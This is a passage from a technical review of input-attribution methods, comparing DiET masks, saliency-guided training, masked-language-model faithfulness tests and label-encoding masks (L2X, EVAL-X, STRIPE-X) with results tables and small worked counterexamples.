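| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays | Hard MNIST, manipulated | Chest X-rays, manipulated |
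|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET masks | 0.461 | 0.821 | 0.454 | 0.631 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 | 0.333 | 0.004 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 | 0.158 | 0.000 |
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

FullGrad adds the contributions of the network's internal bias terms to those of the pixels. A score of 0.821 means that the DiET masks covered about 90% of the noise patch, while 0.017 means that the plain gradient covered about 3%. Part of the gap arises because the masks are made of solid blocks, which match a solid digit or patch better than a speckled gradient map does. Blurring the gradient map would have made the comparison fairer.

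B-cos networks, whose architecture is designed to make their explanations accurate, did better than DiET on Hard MNIST, scoring 0.465, but they didn't train successfully on the X-rays.

The tuned networks gave the same label as the originals on 99.6% of the Hard MNIST images, all of the X-rays and 99.5% of the faces. For the manipulated networks, agreement was between 97.0% and 100%. This agreement makes it less likely that DiET, like adversarial training, explains a different model from the original, but doesn't rule it out. The concern is smallest for the X-rays, where the patch is the only cue the original network relied on.

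Bhalla and colleagues blame misleading maps largely on networks that react to erased distractors. To check that the tuning had removed this reaction, they erased the known distractors and measured the change in the predictions. On Hard MNIST, the change was 0.107 for the original network and 0.027 for the tuned one. On the X-rays, it was 0.0032 and 0.0009 respectively. The original X-ray network hardly reacted to the erasure, yet its plain gradient missed nearly the whole patch. Something else, perhaps saturation, probably caused most of that failure.

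### Does tuning repair the gradient?

The learned masks were the best-performing attributions in these experiments. The paper and its appendix include no gradient maps for the tuned networks, so the results don't show that tuning makes input gradients more reliable.

A network can pass the erasure test perfectly and still have a misleading gradient. Let x₁ be +1 or −1 and determine the label, let x₂ and x₃ each be 0 or 1 at random, and take

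S = x₁ + 5(u³ − u), where u = x₂ − x₃

On every input in the data, u is −1, 0 or 1, so the second term is zero and S = x₁. Replacing x₂ and x₃ with any shared colour gives u = 0, so the output stays the same and the smallest mask correctly keeps only x₁. But the gradient at (1, 1, 0) is (1, 10, −10), which ranks both distractors above the signal.

Tuning may still improve gradients in practice. With moderate random noise added to the images, the tuned Hard MNIST network was 96.1% accurate, compared with 89.2% for the original, which suggests that tuning also made the network less sensitive to small changes. Computing the tuned networks' gradient maps would test this directly.

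### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, used the gradient itself to decide what to mask. At each training step, the program computes the input gradient and replaces the share k of the features with the lowest gradients to get a masked input x̃. Pixels get random values and words get replaced by the last high-ranking word before them. The loss is

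L(x, y) + λ × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

where KL measures how far the predicted probabilities for the masked input differ from those for the original. A network can keep its output steady under random replacement only if it reacts little to the replaced pixels, so their gradients should shrink.

The method relies on the ranking whose reliability is in doubt, so it can reinforce an error. In the ten-coordinate example of leakage, f1 adds up the five coordinates where the signal can appear, while f2 ignores values between −0.5 and 0.5 and marks only the signal. If k is 50%, the five lowest gradients of f1 belong to the five coordinates it never uses, so replacing their values doesn't change the output and f1 incurs no penalty. The gradient of f2 is zero at nine coordinates, so the five chosen nearly always include some where the signal could have appeared. Random values there can exceed 0.5 and change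 the output, so the penalty favours f1, the function that leaks.

The experiments are more encouraging. On MNIST, Ismail and colleagues blacked out the pixels ranked most important and measured how accuracy fell. Their training method reduced the area under the accuracy curve for plain gradients from 3,360 to 1,818 (lower is better). Accuracy on intact images hardly changed: 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST, 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% to 96.9% on a set of bird photographs. Training on CIFAR-10 took about three times as long.

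They also trained networks on three language tasks: judging film reviews, checking claims against sources (FEVER) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). For plain gradients, the table shows the fall in predicted probability with standard training, saliency-guided training and a random ranking, in that order.

| Dataset | Top words removed (higher is better) | Only top words kept (lower is better) |
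|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.200, 0.240, 0.056 | 0.042, 0.013, 0.294 |
| FEVER | 0.007, 0.008, 0.001 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.003 |
| e-SNLI | 0.117, 0.126, 0.058 | 0.420, 0.387, 0.366 |

The training improved every score, but on FEVER and e-SNLI a random ranking still did better when only the top words remained.

The strongest test of saliency-guided training used ten synthetic time-series datasets whose informative features were known. The networks were 99% to 100% accurate, so they must have been using those features. For plain gradients, the training raised precision relative to a random ranking from 0.106 to 0.168 in a convolutional network. Precision stayed below random in a standard recurrent network (−0.113 before, −0.119 after) and a transformer (−0.054 before, −0.062 after).

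*Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) retested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that saliency-guided networks resisted adversarial attacks notably better than standard ones. That robustness is little evidence that their maps mark the right pixels, and the method still seems to lack an independent test of faithfulness.

### Language models trained on masked text

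Language models suit this approach because many already learn by filling in masked words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, adapted one such model, RoBERTa, to 16 classification datasets. They masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. Accuracy on intact text did not fall, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data.

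When every word was masked, an ordinarily fine-tuned model did worse than always guessing the most common class, a clear sign that the masks themselves disrupted its predictions. The new models matched that baseline. A statistical test indicated that text with its top-ranked words masked was in-distribution for the new models but usually out-of-distribution for the ordinary ones. Researchers can therefore run the removal test on the model that will be deployed, without retraining it.

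Madsen and colleagues masked the highest-ranked words a few at a time and recomputed the ranking after each step, so that a redundant word could move up once its duplicate was masked. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between accuracy after masking random words and accuracy after masking the top-ranked ones. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2 contains artificial stories with questions. Leave-one-out masks one word at a time, and beam search looks for the masking order that lowers performance most.

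| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Plain gradients clearly beat a random ranking on both datasets. The paper concludes that methods based on masking are consistently more faithful than gradients, but much of their lead comes from using signed scores. In a signed ranking, the words that support the predicted label are removed first, which can push the model towards the opposite label. When absolute scores are compared, leave-one-out beats the plain gradient by 4.4 points on SST2 but has no lead on bAbI-2.

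These results also can't show that the training made gradients more faithful. Madsen and colleagues didn't score an ordinarily fine-tuned model, because the test isn't valid for such a model. They compared their scores with earlier ones from a retraining test and found the new scores were higher, but the models and procedures differed.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs trained with masking from the start. The model learns to reconstruct text in which any share of the words, from none to all, is masked. It therefore learns that a mask means "no information here", so the mask can serve as the baseline for attribution. The model also passes its internal features through a layer of concepts that people can interpret.

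Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller training runs, the concept layer caused a small loss that did not grow with scale. This is good evidence that a capable language model can be built this way, but the approach doesn't help explain models that already exist.

### Masks that encode the answer

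When masks are learned together with the network that classifies the masked images, the masks themselves can encode the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) with L2X, which trains one network to select pixels and another to predict the label from them. Allowed a single pixel per MNIST digit, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy, although one pixel of a handwritten digit can't carry that much information. The selecting network had classified the digit from the whole image and chosen a pixel whose position indicated the label, and the predicting network had learned to infer the label from that position.

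A retraining test can't detect this, because the new network learns the code too. Jethani and colleagues trained an evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with randomly chosen pixels missing, so that the positions of the gaps carried no information about the label. EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate on the single pixels L2X selected, about the level of guessing. They then trained a network to select pixels for a predictor that had been trained only on randomly masked images. Its selections gave 93.8% accuracy with that predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. The random masks used to fine-tune RoBERTa give the same protection.

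A mask can also carry hidden information through its choice of features, even when it marks only relevant ones. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example with three random bits, a, b and c. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. An explanation marks a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never marks c. If we know only that a is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7. If we also know that the explanation marked a, we can infer that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

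Puli and colleagues call this dependence encoding, meaning that the choice of mask gives the user information about the label beyond the values it reveals. They prove that ROAR gives the explanation in the example a perfect score, because the unmarked bits carry no information about the label once the marked bit is removed. EVAL-X does better, since the explanation with the highest possible score never encodes. But when each explanation may mark only one bit, EVAL-X also scores the example's explanation above one that always marks c. Their own score, STRIPE-X, measures encoding directly and ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does.

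Ordinary attribution methods can have a milder version of the problem if they score features for one chosen class. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) imagine a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain". If the method drops "denies" because the word is evidence against readmission, a patient with a 55% chance of readmission may appear to have an 80% chance. Signed gradient maps can make this error, whereas maps of absolute values can still rank "denies" highly.

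DiET is vulnerable to encoding because it tunes the network only on the masks it has learned. Bhalla and colleagues present this as an advantage over tuning on random masks because it leaves the network more accurate. On the X-rays, the masks' overlap of 0.821 with the noise patch rules out an arbitrary code, which would not be expected to land there. The masks also generally beat gradient methods in a removal test on the original networks, which had never learned any code.

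The evidence is weaker for the CelebA faces, where the masks marked plausible cues such as hair, glasses and bow ties, but there is no known correct answer to check them against. When Bhalla and colleagues erased the 80% of pixels ranked highest, the tuned network's accuracy fell to 33.9%, compared with 58.7% when they erased a random 80%. Their conclusion that the pixels outside the signal carry no information about hair colour doesn't follow, because DiET had trained the network to ignore those pixels. They could test the claim with an evaluator trained on random masks, which they did train for Hard MNIST and the X-rays, but used only to compare how strongly different networks react to an erased distractor.
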